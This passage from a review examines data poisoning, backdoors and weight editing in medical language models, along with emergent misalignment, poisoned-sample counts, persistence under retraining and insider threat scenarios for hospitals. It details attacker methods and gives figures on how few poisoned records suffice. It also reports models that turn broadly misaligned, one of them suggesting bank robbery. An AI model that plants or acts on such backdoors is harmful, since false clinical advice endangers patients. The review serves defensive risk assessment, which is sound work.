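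A model trained on 10% false answers would therefore give the false answer about 10% of the time. If the software always picks the more probable answer, the false one would not appear until more than 50% of the training answers were false. Real models won't follow this rule exactly, because they start with medical knowledge and see each example only a few times. The rule still explains part of the levelling off for CT scans and X-rays. After clean fine-tuning, GPT-4o already ordered these for more than 70% of patients, so the false answers could raise the rate by less than 30 percentage points.

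A backdoor avoids this limit. If every false answer follows a trigger, then p is 1 for inputs with the trigger and 0 for all others, and the model can learn both rules without conflict. An attacker may therefore need only a small share of the data for a backdoor but a large share to change the advice given to every patient.

The same reasoning suggests that correct examples protect a model only if they cover the subject under attack. *Silent Sabotage During Fine-Tuning* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on compact medical language models. The attacker contributes fine-tuning examples with faulty medical reasoning to make the model worse at one medical subject without any trigger. Accuracy on that subject fell significantly only when the training data contained no correct examples of it. Trying to overwrite the model's factual knowledge was ineffective.

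A hospital's notes contain thousands of correct examples about pneumonia or diabetes, but may contain only a few about a rare cancer, or none if the export left out the department that treats it.

### Earlier attacks on clinical notes

Two studies from 2024 used older and much smaller models. In *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, Das, Tariq and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned BioGPT, a biomedical model built like GPT-2, on 65,000 de-identified notes about breast cancer patients at the Mayo Clinic. They left the notes unaltered and put the false material in a separate set of questions and answers, in which a fluent answer recommended an unsuitable drug or procedure. They assumed an attacker who can add these examples to the training data but can't see or change the model's weights.

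The poisoned models used the attacker's chosen terms much more often than the clean ones. When asked how to treat diarrhoea during breast cancer treatment, for example, one poisoned model generated an answer recommending a drug that protects the bladder during chemotherapy. The team counted any answer containing the chosen term as a successful attack, even if the mention was harmless. Das and colleagues call these terms "triggers", but the terms appear in the model's answers and do not activate hidden behaviour, so the attack is not a backdoor in the sense used here.

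The researchers conclude that the poisoned answers are very hard to distinguish from clean ones. This is true of their fluency, as the score for coherence between question and answer was 0.59 for the poisoned model and 0.56 for the clean one, both fine-tuned on the breast cancer notes. But the overlap with the reference answers fell from 1.00 to 0.73, so the difference was detectable when the answers were compared with correct ones.

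In *BadCLM*, Lyu, Bi and colleagues (2024) built a backdoor into four BERT-type text classifiers while fine-tuning them to predict from MIMIC-III notes whether a patient would die in hospital. They used 14,068 hospital visits for training and 3,107 for testing. They poisoned examples by inserting a trigger into the note and changing the recorded outcome. They also changed the training procedure to make some parts of the model concentrate on the trigger, so the attacker must control both the data and the training.

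When the trigger was present, the models made the prediction the attacker wanted in 88% to 91% of cases. On ordinary notes, their AUROC stayed within 0.03 of that of the clean models. An attacker could use such a backdoor to make a dying patient look safe and delay treatment.

The direction of the attack affects how much the success rate proves. Only 359 of the 3,107 test patients died, so a model that predicted survival for everyone would be right 88% of the time. It would also score 100% on an attack meant to turn "death" into "survival", without having any backdoor. The opposite attack is better evidence of a backdoor, because it made the model predict death for 90% of the targeted survivors while its accuracy on ordinary notes remained 89%. The AUROC values in this part of the paper are less reliable, because they differ between the two directions (0.75 and 0.91) even on clean data, where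 the planned attack should make no difference.

Later experiments produced backdoors in models that write text. In *SCOUT* (2025), which presents a defence, attack success rates on seven small medical chatbots ranged from 31% to 100% before any defence was applied. *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems* (2026) used larger models, with seven and eight billion parameters, fine-tuned for psychological counselling. Between 100 and 500 poisoned examples, less than 0.6% of the rounds of conversation, were enough to teach them a hidden behaviour. That share is much smaller than Yang and colleagues needed, as the calculation above would suggest. The behaviour rarely appeared without the trigger, and counselling quality stayed about the same.

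### Changing the weights without training data

Some attacks that look like data poisoning involve no training data. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) edited the weights of trained models directly. An attacker needs a copy of the model, which anyone can download if it is open, and a way to get others to use the altered version.

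The method treats part of the model as a memory. One layer receives a pattern k that represents a subject, such as insulin, and its weight matrix W turns it into a pattern v that represents what the model associates with that subject:

Wk = v

The attacker replaces W with a slightly different matrix that gives a false association for k and leaves the results for most other subjects nearly unchanged. Each edit changed about 1.1% of the weights, or about 66 million numbers in a model with six billion parameters, all in one matrix.

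Han and colleagues tested the method on 1,025 false biomedical facts, using four models with six to eight billion parameters. They compared the probabilities of the true and false statements before and after each edit and averaged the results. The 1,025 facts are therefore best read as separate test cases, not as the number of false facts one model can hold at once. After an edit, the false statement became much more probable and the true one less probable, even when the team rephrased the question. A model that had learned to link a blood-pressure drug with high blood sugar repeated the error in other contexts.

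In a second test, the researchers wrote 1,048 false statements based on US medical licensing questions and used them to edit Llama 3. The edited model gave a different answer to 36% of the questions. Some of the new answers may have been correct, since the unedited model made many mistakes. Perplexity did not change, so it would not have revealed the edits.

Direct editing also inserted the chosen fact more reliably than fine-tuning on the false statements, and it had less effect on unrelated answers. Das and colleagues got worse results when they edited BioGPT. The edited model's overlap with the reference answers was 0.31, compared with 0.73 for the model poisoned through fine-tuning.

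It is unclear whether such an edit would survive retraining by a hospital. Han and colleagues argue that it would carry over to models fine-tuned from the edited one, but they tested persistence by asking about the false fact at the start and end of a conversation, with unrelated questions in between. A model's weights do not change during a conversation, so the test did not measure the effect of retraining.

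Guarding against model editing and data poisoning requires different checks. A hospital that checks every note in its training data would still miss an edited model, but it could detect the edit by comparing the model file with the original developer's copy. That comparison would not reveal false text in the pretraining data, because the developer's copy would have been trained on the same text.

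### From bad medical advice to misconduct elsewhere

Fine-tuning a model on false medical answers can also change how it behaves outside medicine. After fine-tuning on harmful data from one narrow area, such as insecure computer code, some models give answers to unrelated questions that express malicious intentions or recommend crimes. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI showed in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that training a model on wrong health advice is enough to make it misaligned. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 health questions, each with a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers and did the same for law, car maintenance and other subjects. They asked the models 44 questions and counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intention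 to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical.

Training on wrong advice made the models misaligned in every subject, while training on correct advice did not. Subtly wrong answers had slightly more effect than absurd ones, which is worrying because a reviewer is less likely to notice subtle errors. The misconduct extended beyond the subject of the training data. For example, a model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. However, ten of the 44 questions were about health, so the score for models trained on medical advice partly measures behaviour within the training subject.

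To find out how much bad data it takes to misalign a model, Wang and colleagues kept the training set at 6,000 examples and replaced some of the correct health answers with subtly wrong ones. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the answers, or 1,500 examples, were wrong. When the bad data was insecure code, it took 75%. They caution that 25% is not a lower limit, since other poisoning attacks have worked with much smaller shares.

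The team examined the models with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into recognisable features. One feature, which normally responds to the speech of morally dubious characters, became more active when only 5% of the health answers used for fine-tuning were wrong, even though the misalignment score was still zero. Strengthening this feature in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned models reduced them. These results suggest that misalignment spreads beyond health questions because the model imitates a character who would give bad advice. Doing so makes all the bad health answers more probable, but such a character also behaves badly in other contexts.

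Results from other experiments differ on how easily this happens. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), all four models tested became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three sets of bad advice, one of them medical. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), a training set of half bad medical advice and half ordinary chat had a negligible effect on Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, although the share of bad advice was twice what had affected GPT-4o. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent misalignment in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, and stopping the training earlier usually prevented it.

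Model size can't be the whole explanation. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) produced misalignment in every model they tested, including some with only one billion parameters. The training data was bad advice about careers, cars and education, with no good advice mixed in. For a seven-billion-parameter model, about 300 examples of bad career advice had roughly the same effect as the full set of 5,900. A few hundred bad examples can therefore be enough to cause misalignment when used alone, while a much larger number may have little visible effect if the rest of the data is good.

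Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that mixing in good data can hide misalignment without removing it. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were poisonous, and the poisonous ones were all for one type of dish. The model gave no misaligned answers to standard test questions, but on three questions that touched on a related subject, 1.4% to 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. The effect was stronger with insecure code. A model trained on 20% insecure code and 80% helpful chat gave almost no misaligned answers in the standard test, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt resembled the coding examples.

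None of the data in these hidden cases was medical. If the result carries over to medical data, a clinical model trained partly on harmful advice could pass a general safety test but still behave badly when prompts look like patient records. A hospital would have to run its safety tests in the same format clinicians use with the model.

Retraining on good data seems to remove general misalignment more easily than misalignment tied to a particular context. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. Almost all of the misalignment disappeared within 35 training steps of four examples each. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned. But Dubiński and colleagues trained similar models on up to 10,000 examples of harmless chat and could still produce misaligned answers with prompts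 that resembled the insecure code.

Accidental errors in hospital notes seem unlikely to cause emergent misalignment. The bad advice in these experiments was deliberately and repeatedly wrong, whereas most notes record treatment meant to help the patient. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on ordinary human-written text, broad misalignment appeared only in models that had become slightly incoherent or had been slightly misaligned from the start. A fine-tuning set of AI-written answers is a more plausible source, because one bad instruction to the model writing them could make thousands of answers wrong in the same way.

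### What this means for hospital retraining

In the most alarming experiments, the attacker supplies the model or its training data. The attacker writes the whole fine-tuning set in Yang et al., runs the training in Lyu et al., and edits the finished model in Han et al. A nurse or an intruder who can alter some of a hospital's notes can do none of these things. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that a hospital can receive a harmful model that seems to work normally, but weaker evidence that someone could produce one by tampering with the hospital's notes.

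False notes also affect a model less directly than false answers do. Yang and colleagues trained their models on answers to the same questions that they later asked. A falsified discharge note might record that a patient took two incompatible drugs and recovered well. A model that learns to predict the text of such notes may treat the combination as normal, but it has not been trained to recommend it. If the hospital fine-tunes a model to predict readmission, a false note may have little effect unless the attacker can also change the outcome label, which usually comes from another part of the hospital's database.

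The danger depends more on the share of false notes among those that mention the same topic than on their share of the whole training set. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model on 50,000 notes, and 100 of them (0.2%) contain the same false claim about a drug. If 10,000 notes mention the drug, 1% of them contain the false claim, but if 120 notes mention it, 83% do. By the rule q = p, the model would rarely repeat the claim in the first case and would usually repeat it in the second. This calculation ignores the model's earlier training, which would protect against false claims about well-known drugs more than about new ones.

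Xie and colleagues' result supports this, since their attack worked only where correct examples were missing. A hospital could use this to choose which notes to check by hand. Reading 100 of the 50,000 notes at random would turn up a false one less than 20% of the time, while reading all 120 notes about the rare drug would turn up all the false ones.

Retraining on accurate notes might also weaken an attack already in the model, but the evidence is mixed and indirect. Fine-tuning on correct medical answers did not significantly help Alber and colleagues' poisoned model, while a small amount of correct data removed most of the misconduct in Wang and colleagues' model. The two models had been damaged in different ways, and neither team used hospital notes. A fairly simple experiment, still missing, would be to retrain a clinical language model with a known backdoor on a year of real notes and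 measure the attack success rate before and after.

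## How many poisoned records an attack needs

An attacker who falsifies 250 notes would poison 0.5% of the archive at a hospital with 50,000 notes, but only 0.005% at a hospital with 5 million. If the attack's success depends on the share of poisoned notes, the attacker would have to falsify 25,000 notes at the larger hospital to get the same effect. If it depends on the number, 250 notes would do as much harm at either hospital, so a growing archive would give no protection.

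The experiments mostly suggest that a backdoor's success depends on the absolute number of poisoned records. The number needed to make a model give false advice without a trigger seems to depend on how many correct records cover the same subject.

### 250 documents among billions of tokens

Souly, Rando and colleagues ran the largest test, described in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They followed a common rule of 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the smallest model got 12 billion tokens and the largest 260 billion. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the usual amount. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, and the team ran each combination three times.

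The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Gibberish has a very high perplexity, so the attack is easy to measure during pretraining, though it is not a realistic medical attack. The team counted a perplexity rise of more than 50 as a success. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so the arithmetic for 250 of them is:

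250 × 1,680 = 420,000 poisoned tokens

share for the largest model: 420,000 / 260 billion ≈ 0.00016%

share for the smallest model: 420,000 / 12 billion = 0.0035%

The poisoned share of the training text was about 22 times higher for the smallest model than for the largest, yet the attack worked about equally well on both. Larger models learn more from each example, which could have offset their extra clean text. But the number of poisoned documents still determined success when Souly and colleagues kept the model size fixed and varied the amount of training text fourfold.

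The same researchers got a similar result with a different backdoor, which made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share of the training data from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on. However, the attack needed more poisoned examples when many of them fell in the same batch, the group of examples used for a single weight update.

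### The same test in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. For every poisoned example, they added a harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. The rest of the data was harmless, and the total ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The models still refused nearly all harmful requests that had no trigger or had only a phrase resembling it.

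The team fitted a formula to the results, where n is the total number of examples and β the number of poisoned ones:

attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

According to this formula, an attack needs about 30 poisoned examples among 1,000 to reach an 80% success rate, and about 34 among 100,000. Other formulas would fit the data about as well, so the small size of the increase matters more than the exact numbers.

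The training settings mattered more than the amount of clean data. GPT-3.5 Turbo needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to learn the German backdoor with a success rate above 80%, at all three dataset sizes. But when the team changed the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, the number ranged from 20 at the highest rate to 90 at the lowest.

On 100 easy science questions, the original Llama model got 95% right, a poisoned one got 75%, and a control model fine-tuned without poison got 50%. The loss came from fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples, but comparing only the original and poisoned models would have suggested that the poison caused it. A developer choosing between the two fine-tuned models on this test would have picked the poisoned one.

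### False advice and the share of poisoned data

In the medical experiments by Yang and colleagues, some harms kept growing until at least 750 of the 1,000 training examples were poisoned, far more than the 30 or so needed to attack Llama 3.1. However, the training set was always the same size, so the number and share of poisoned examples rose together, and the experiments can't show which mattered.

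*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* concludes that the number of poisoned records determines whether an attack succeeds across all types of healthcare AI. Part of its evidence is that imaging models needed 200 to 400 poisoned examples for a backdoor, whether they trained on 10,000 images or a million. This is good evidence about backdoors, but it doesn't justify the same conclusion about attacks that make a model give false advice without a trigger.

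Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (*Layer of Truth*, 2025) directly tested what happens when true and false statements compete. They continued pretraining models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on statements about 52 subjects, such as the atomic number of gold, and varied the share of statements that were false. Typically, 25% to 35% of the models' answers matched neither the true nor the false statement. The last column excludes these answers, assuming they made up 30% of the total at every share of false statements.

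| False statements in training | False answers, share of all answers | False answers, share of clear answers (rough calculation) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 5–9% | 7–13% |
| 50% | 27–33% | 39–47% |
| 90–100% | 55–64% | 79–91% |

The last column is close to the rule q = p from the previous section, by which a model repeats a false answer about as often as that answer appears in training. When the share of false answers was high, the models repeated them somewhat less often than the rule predicts, perhaps because they had already learned the correct answers. A model's preference on a given fact often stayed stable for a long time and then flipped quickly, so a test shortly before the flip would have found nothing wrong.

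An attacker might instead want to make the whole model worse. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much randomly poisoned text raised perplexity on clean text, compared with a clean model of the same size. If ε is the poisoned share, the relative increase was roughly:

increase ≈ C × ε^a

The approximation used earlier for forgetting gives a = 2, because if a small poisoned share ε moves the weights by an amount proportional to ε, the rise in loss, ½ d'Hd, is proportional to ε². Reducing the share tenfold would then reduce the damage a hundredfold. The measured exponent was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and training time. Halder and colleagues suggest that rare but informative examples in real text cause the difference. In either case, a few hundred bad notes among millions would barely affect overall perplexity,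 although a similar number could be enough for a backdoor.

### Why a small number can be enough

A possible explanation is that clean examples counteract a poisoned one only when they give a different answer to the same kind of input. This is an inference from separate experiments, because none of these teams varied the number of such clean examples while keeping the number of poisoned ones fixed.

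If a backdoor's trigger appears only in poisoned notes, no clean note shows the model a different response to that trigger, however large the archive grows. A larger archive does help against poisoning that has no trigger, because accurate notes on the same subject dilute the false ones. For example, 250 notes that make a false claim about a drug are 2.4% of the notes on that drug when 10,000 others are accurate, and 0.25% when 100,000 are.

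The fine-tuning tests by Souly and colleagues fit this explanation. The researchers added up to 100,000 clean examples, but none contained the trigger, so none showed the model a normal response to it.

Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) tested poisoning without a trigger phrase in *PoisonForge*. They fine-tuned 12 open models, with 2 to 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 clean examples and 10 poisoned ones. The poisoned examples taught the models to include a chosen item, such as a country or a year, in their answers on one task, which in the main test was writing a poem from a title.

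On average, 38.8% of the poems contained the chosen item. Eleven of the 12 models exceeded 70% in the most successful of 16 versions of the attack, though picking the best of 16 favors a high figure. The item appeared in only about 0.5% of answers on other tasks, and scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed.

Only 1% of the training examples were poisoned, but these included every poem, since the clean examples came from 20 other tasks. The poetry task itself therefore worked as a trigger. Ten false notes about a very rare disease could work the same way if a hospital has no accurate notes about that disease.

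Sun and colleagues can't separate number from share, since they nearly always used ten poisoned examples. They did find several other factors that changed the result:

| Comparison | Average attack success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Answers of 100 words, then of 1,000 words | 33.7%, then 11.4% |
| Training on the answers only, then on questions and answers | 38.6%, then 17.7% |
| LoRA, then full fine-tuning | 43.1%, then 4.7% |

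The last comparison matters to hospitals because LoRA costs less. The team thinks LoRA concentrates the effect of the poison in a small set of weights. But they also used a learning rate ten times higher for LoRA, which could explain much of the gap, since a higher rate made poisoning much easier in the GPT-3.5 experiments. Model size had no significant effect.

Some findings fit the explanation less well. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text that included false praise, with no trigger, for one of two competing companies, such as the vaccine makers Pfizer and Moderna. They report only the poisoned share of the training data, but multiplying it by the size of the training set (about 40 tokens per parameter) gives the number of poisoned tokens.

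| Model size | Poisoned share | Poisoned tokens (calculated) | Shift towards the favoured company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | 11.1 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points |

Models with similar numbers of poisoned tokens shifted by similar amounts, even though their poisoned shares differed tenfold. The match is not always this close. With roughly 500,000 to 600,000 poisoned tokens, the shift was 16.0 points for a model with 150 million parameters and 11.2 for the largest. Still, the number of poisoned tokens seems to matter here even without a trigger. Perhaps few web pages compare the same two companies directly, so little text contradicted the false praise, or larger models learned more from each example.

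A model can also learn a false claim when its training data includes the correct one. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) reports that models trained on contradictory data did not filter out a false rule if it was consistent. A hundred hospital notes with the same false claim will not cancel out, though scattered typing errors may largely do so.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) most seriously challenges 250 as a general figure. The team pretrained models on 100 billion tokens, then trained them on clean data to operate a computer as agents. The backdoor made the agent run an attacker's command. With 2,500 poisoned documents, the largest model ran the command for only 1.4% of test prompts, even though a prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts worked. Those documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly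 more than the 420,000 that were enough to produce gibberish. A more complicated behaviour that has to survive further training probably needs more poison.

Hu and colleagues also compared two kinds of trigger, with 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned. A rare string of characters worked for 10.5% of prompts and a piece of ordinary text for 92.7%. If a trigger's success depended only on the lack of contrary examples, the rare string should have worked at least as well. The two triggers appeared in different kinds of request, which may account for some of the gap. Because ordinary text can also be a trigger, a developer can't rule out a backdoor by searching the training data for strange phrases.

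None of these pretraining experiments used a model with more than 13 billion parameters. Today's strongest models are much larger, and it is unknown whether the same numbers apply to them.

### What later clean training removes

If a hospital trains a poisoned model further on accurate notes, the backdoor may fade, but the rate has varied between experiments. Souly and colleagues took models that had learned the German backdoor almost perfectly and continued pretraining them on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The attack's success rate declined slowly and unevenly. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps, and the team could not explain why.

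In another run, the backdoor weakened roughly logarithmically, so going from 100 to 1,000 clean steps removes about as much of it as going from 1,000 to 10,000. The clean training also quickly stopped the model from reacting to phrases that merely resembled the trigger, which made the backdoor harder to discover because users were less likely to set it off by accident.

Clean fine-tuning worked much better in the same study. When up to 100,000 harmless examples followed the poisoned ones, the attack success rate on Llama 3.1 fell almost to zero. Targeted training needed far less data. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 examples of German questions with English answers brought the attack success rate below 30%. But targeted training requires knowing which behaviour to correct, as the team did, and a hospital whose model had a hidden backdoor wouldn't know this. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual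 Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) considers attackers who plant a backdoor before release and can't predict what later users will train the model on.

Results from 2026 differ on whether clean training removes the effects of poisoning. In Hu and colleagues' largest model, which had four billion parameters, the ordinary-text backdoor worked for 92.0% of prompts after the first stage of clean training and 92.7% after the last. It was much weaker in their smaller models, at 51.9% and 13.1%. In Graf and colleagues' models, however, clean instruction training removed most of the company preference, and removed more in the larger models. With 0.1% poisoned data, the shift in preference fell from 19.0 to 2.6 points in the largest model and from 18.6 to 7.4 in the smallest.

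The preference may have been easier to remove because it was only a modest shift between two plausible answers. A lack of contrary examples doesn't obviously explain the difference, since general chat data probably also contains few comparisons of the two companies.

A model can also stop stating a false belief in direct answers while the belief still affects decisions. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained models on false statements about capital cities, such as that Berlin is the capital of France. They then had each model answer yes-or-no questions, and a fixed program used the answers to decide which city was the capital. Training on the true statements corrected the models' direct answers but not the program's decisions.

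They found a similar effect with real Facebook posts that exaggerated the number of arson arrests during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. With further training, models could stop repeating the false number but still describe arson arrests. Models trained on the false posts mentioned these arrests in 15 of 36 accounts of the fires, compared with 1 of 36 for models trained on neutral text.

If this carries over to medicine, a hospital that retrains a model on corrected notes would have to check both the drug dose the model gives and the summaries and recommendations that depend on that dose to confirm that the correction worked.

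### Retraining every year

How long poison lasts depends partly on whether a hospital retrains each year from its previous model or from a fresh base model. Suppose someone adds 50 false notes a year for five years, and in the fifth year staff find and delete all 250. Retraining a clean base model on the corrected archive removes the effect completely. If the hospital instead continues from last year's model, deleting the notes does not remove what the model already learned from them. The hospital would have to rely on later clean training or go back to a version trained before the first false note was added.

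If nobody finds the poisoned notes, training a new model from scratch helps less. A new model that trains on the whole archive trains on all 250 at once. One that trains only on the latest year's notes gets 50, but it loses the older notes that protect against forgetting and model collapse. A model that the hospital updates each year also trains on 50 at a time, and its backdoor may weaken between updates. Whether small yearly additions add up is an open question, because the experiments on the number of poisoned examples put them all into a single round of training.

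A fresh base can also bring in poison from outside the hospital, because a newer base model has learned from newer web pages.

Random checks become less useful as the archive grows. If staff read 1,000 randomly chosen notes, they have about a 99% chance of seeing at least one of 250 false notes in an archive of 50,000, but only about a 5% chance in an archive of 5 million. They would also have to recognise the note as false.

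## Threat scenarios, known incidents and reporting rules

The published record contains no confirmed case of a poisoned clinical language model, so security researchers work with scenarios. A scenario describes who the attacker is, what they can access and how the damage gets from the training data to patients. Researchers can use it to identify a possible route and the safeguard that would block it, but not to estimate how likely an attack is to succeed, because an attack can be unlikely even when each step is plausible. For example, an attack that needs five independent steps, each with a 70% chance of working, succeeds only about 17% of the time (0.7^5 ≈ 0.17).

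### Eight constructed scenarios

Farhad Abtahi and three colleagues built the eight scenarios in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (2026) from 41 security studies. They prioritized studies that reported reproducible attacks, so their evidence probably underrepresents failed attacks. The table shows their confidence in each scenario and their estimate of how long the attack would go unnoticed.

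| Scenario | Confidence | Estimated time to detection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Altered X-rays in the training data of a pneumonia model | Medium | 6–12 months |
| Biased clinician feedback to a language model | Medium | 6–12 months |
| False feedback to an operating-room scheduling system | Medium | 3–6 months |
| One hospital corrupts a shared pathology model | Medium | More than 1 year |
| Falsified visits transcribed into records | Low | More than 1 year, or never |
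| Altered organ-transplant records | Low | 3–5 years |
| Altered records used to train a crisis-triage model | Low | More than 1 year |
| Compromised vendor model | Medium | More than 1 year |

"Medium" means that studies in related fields support the scenario, and "low" means that the team extrapolated with significant uncertainty. No scenario was rated "high", which required direct support from studies relevant to healthcare. The ratings measure the strength of the evidence that an attack is feasible, not the likelihood that someone will try it.

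The detection times are expert judgement, as Abtahi and colleagues state in a note on their methods. However, their summary of findings lists 6 to 12 months next to the empirical results, and other passages give 6 to 24 months or more than 12 to 24. A hospital can reasonably use these figures to decide how long to keep old models and training sets, but not to predict how quickly its own staff would notice an attack. The team proposes watching for disagreement between several models to detect attacks sooner, but has not tested this.

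Most of the scenarios assume an insider with an ordinary job, such as a radiology technician, a data analyst or a research coordinator. This person can add or change data but has no access to the model's code or the computers that train it. This assumption is the most convincing part of the analysis, because many hospital employees have this kind of access. Training a model in-house doesn't remove the risk, because the same employees supply the data. Record systems usually log who changed what. The log won't show that a note is false, but once staff find one false note, they can check everything else the same person wrote.

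### Four routes into a language model

In the feedback scenario, someone with access to the feedback system adds 100 to 200 biased examples to the 1,000 to 5,000 that a hospital uses to adapt a language model. The model then recommends certain drugs when a patient's case contains subtle cues. The poisoned share would be between 2% and 20%. Even at 2%, a reviewer who read 100 random examples would have about an 87% chance of seeing at least one poisoned example. Recognising it would be harder, because a preference for one reasonable drug over another looks like normal variation between doctors.

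In the falsified-visits scenario, several hundred recruits see doctors over 12 to 18 months and describe invented symptoms. An AI scribe transcribes the conversations, and the hospital later trains its models on the notes. The attacker doesn't need to break into any system, and each note accurately records what the patient said. Abtahi and colleagues estimate the cost at $20,000 to $200,000, but that covers only payments to the recruits. They would also have to keep the secret for more than a year. Examinations and tests would still show that the recruits were healthy. Those normal results could help an attacker who wants a model to treat a dangerous symptom as harmless, but real patients with the same symptom would supply contrary examples.

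Hospitals that train a model together usually use federated learning. Each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends only the changes in the weights to a coordinator, who combines them. Suppose that for one weight, four honest hospitals each send a change of 1 and a compromised fifth sends 46. The average change is 10, almost entirely because of the compromised hospital, while the median is still 1. Coordinators can use the median or similar methods as a defence, but Abtahi and colleagues point out that an attacker can keep its changes within the range sent by honest hospitals. This limits the damage in each round, but the damage can build up over many rounds. Their scenario involves a model for pathology images, but hospitals could train a language model in the same way.

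The vendor scenario would affect the most patients. An attacker poisons a medical model before its developer sells it, and 50 to 200 institutions then adapt it to their own needs. As a precedent, Abtahi and colleagues cite the SolarWinds attack, in which intruders tampered with a company's software before the company sent it to thousands of organisations. The attack shows that intruders can get inside a vendor, but it is little evidence of whether a backdoor in a model would survive each hospital's fine-tuning.

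Experiments differ on whether a backdoor survives retraining, so a hospital can't assume either outcome for a model it has bought. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) put a backdoor into an image model for US traffic signs, then retrained it on clean images of Swedish ones. The retrained model was right on 74.9% of ordinary signs and 61.6% of signs with the trigger, compared with 72.7% and 70.2% for a model without the backdoor. The damage survived, but the team had retrained only the last layers. For language models, Goh and colleagues cite research by Anthropic in which backdoors persisted through three common kinds of safety training. But in experiments by Souly and colleagues, fine-tuning on clean data almost eliminated a backdoor in Llama 3.1.

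### Whether 100 to 500 records are enough

Abtahi and colleagues write that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise healthcare AI regardless of the training set's size, typically with a success rate of at least 60%. They present these figures by type of clinical system, but the main studies they cite as evidence did not test clinical systems.

*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) is cited for language models in clinical documentation. The team fine-tuned models with 770 million to 11 billion parameters to judge whether a text was positive or negative, or whether it was toxic. The trigger was the name James Bond, and as few as 100 poisoned examples made the models tend to rate hostile texts as positive when they mentioned him. The effect also appeared in 13 sets of texts not used in training, and accuracy on ordinary texts did not suffer.

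This supports the idea that a small number of examples can plant a backdoor. However, the training set had only about 5,000 examples, so 100 poisoned examples made up 2% of it. Wan and colleagues did not vary the amount of clean data in these tests, so the results don't show whether the attack depends on the number of poisoned examples or their share of the training set. Abtahi and colleagues also cite the study for an attack on federated training, which Wan and colleagues did not test.

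*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) describes an attack on reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this training method, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. The language model then trains to write answers that the reward model scores highly. In the attack, a dishonest rater adds a trigger to harmful requests and marks the more harmful answer as the better one.

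The first stage, the reward model, was easy to corrupt. With 0.5% of the conversations poisoned, or 212, the smaller reward model preferred the safer answer in only 42.5% of test pairs that contained the trigger, compared with 73.3% for a clean model. Corrupting the finished language model took about 5% of the data, or about 2,100 of the roughly 42,500 conversations. An attack limited to one subject worked at 3%, or nearly 1,300. Abtahi and colleagues write that such attacks succeed with less than 1% of the data, which is true of the reward model but not of the language model that a clinician would use.

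Rando and Tramèr also trained for two passes over data that was 3% poisoned. The attack worked, but less well than a single pass with 5% poisoned, even though the model had processed more poisoned prompts in total. They concluded that the share of poisoned data mattered more than the number of poisoned prompts. The second pass repeated the same prompts, however, so the test doesn't show what would happen with new ones. If success depends on the share, the 100 to 200 biased examples in the clinician-feedback scenario would be enough at a hospital with 1,000 examples but would fall short of 5% at one with 5,000.

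The evidence on imaging is weaker. The previous section accepted the claim that a few hundred poisoned images are enough for a backdoor at any dataset size. Abtahi and colleagues base that claim on a later version of *BadNets*, in which Gu and colleagues used handwritten digits and traffic signs. Gu and colleagues reported success on the digits when 10% of the training images, or thousands of images, were poisoned. They did not establish whether a few hundred would have been enough, so their experiments do not support the claim.

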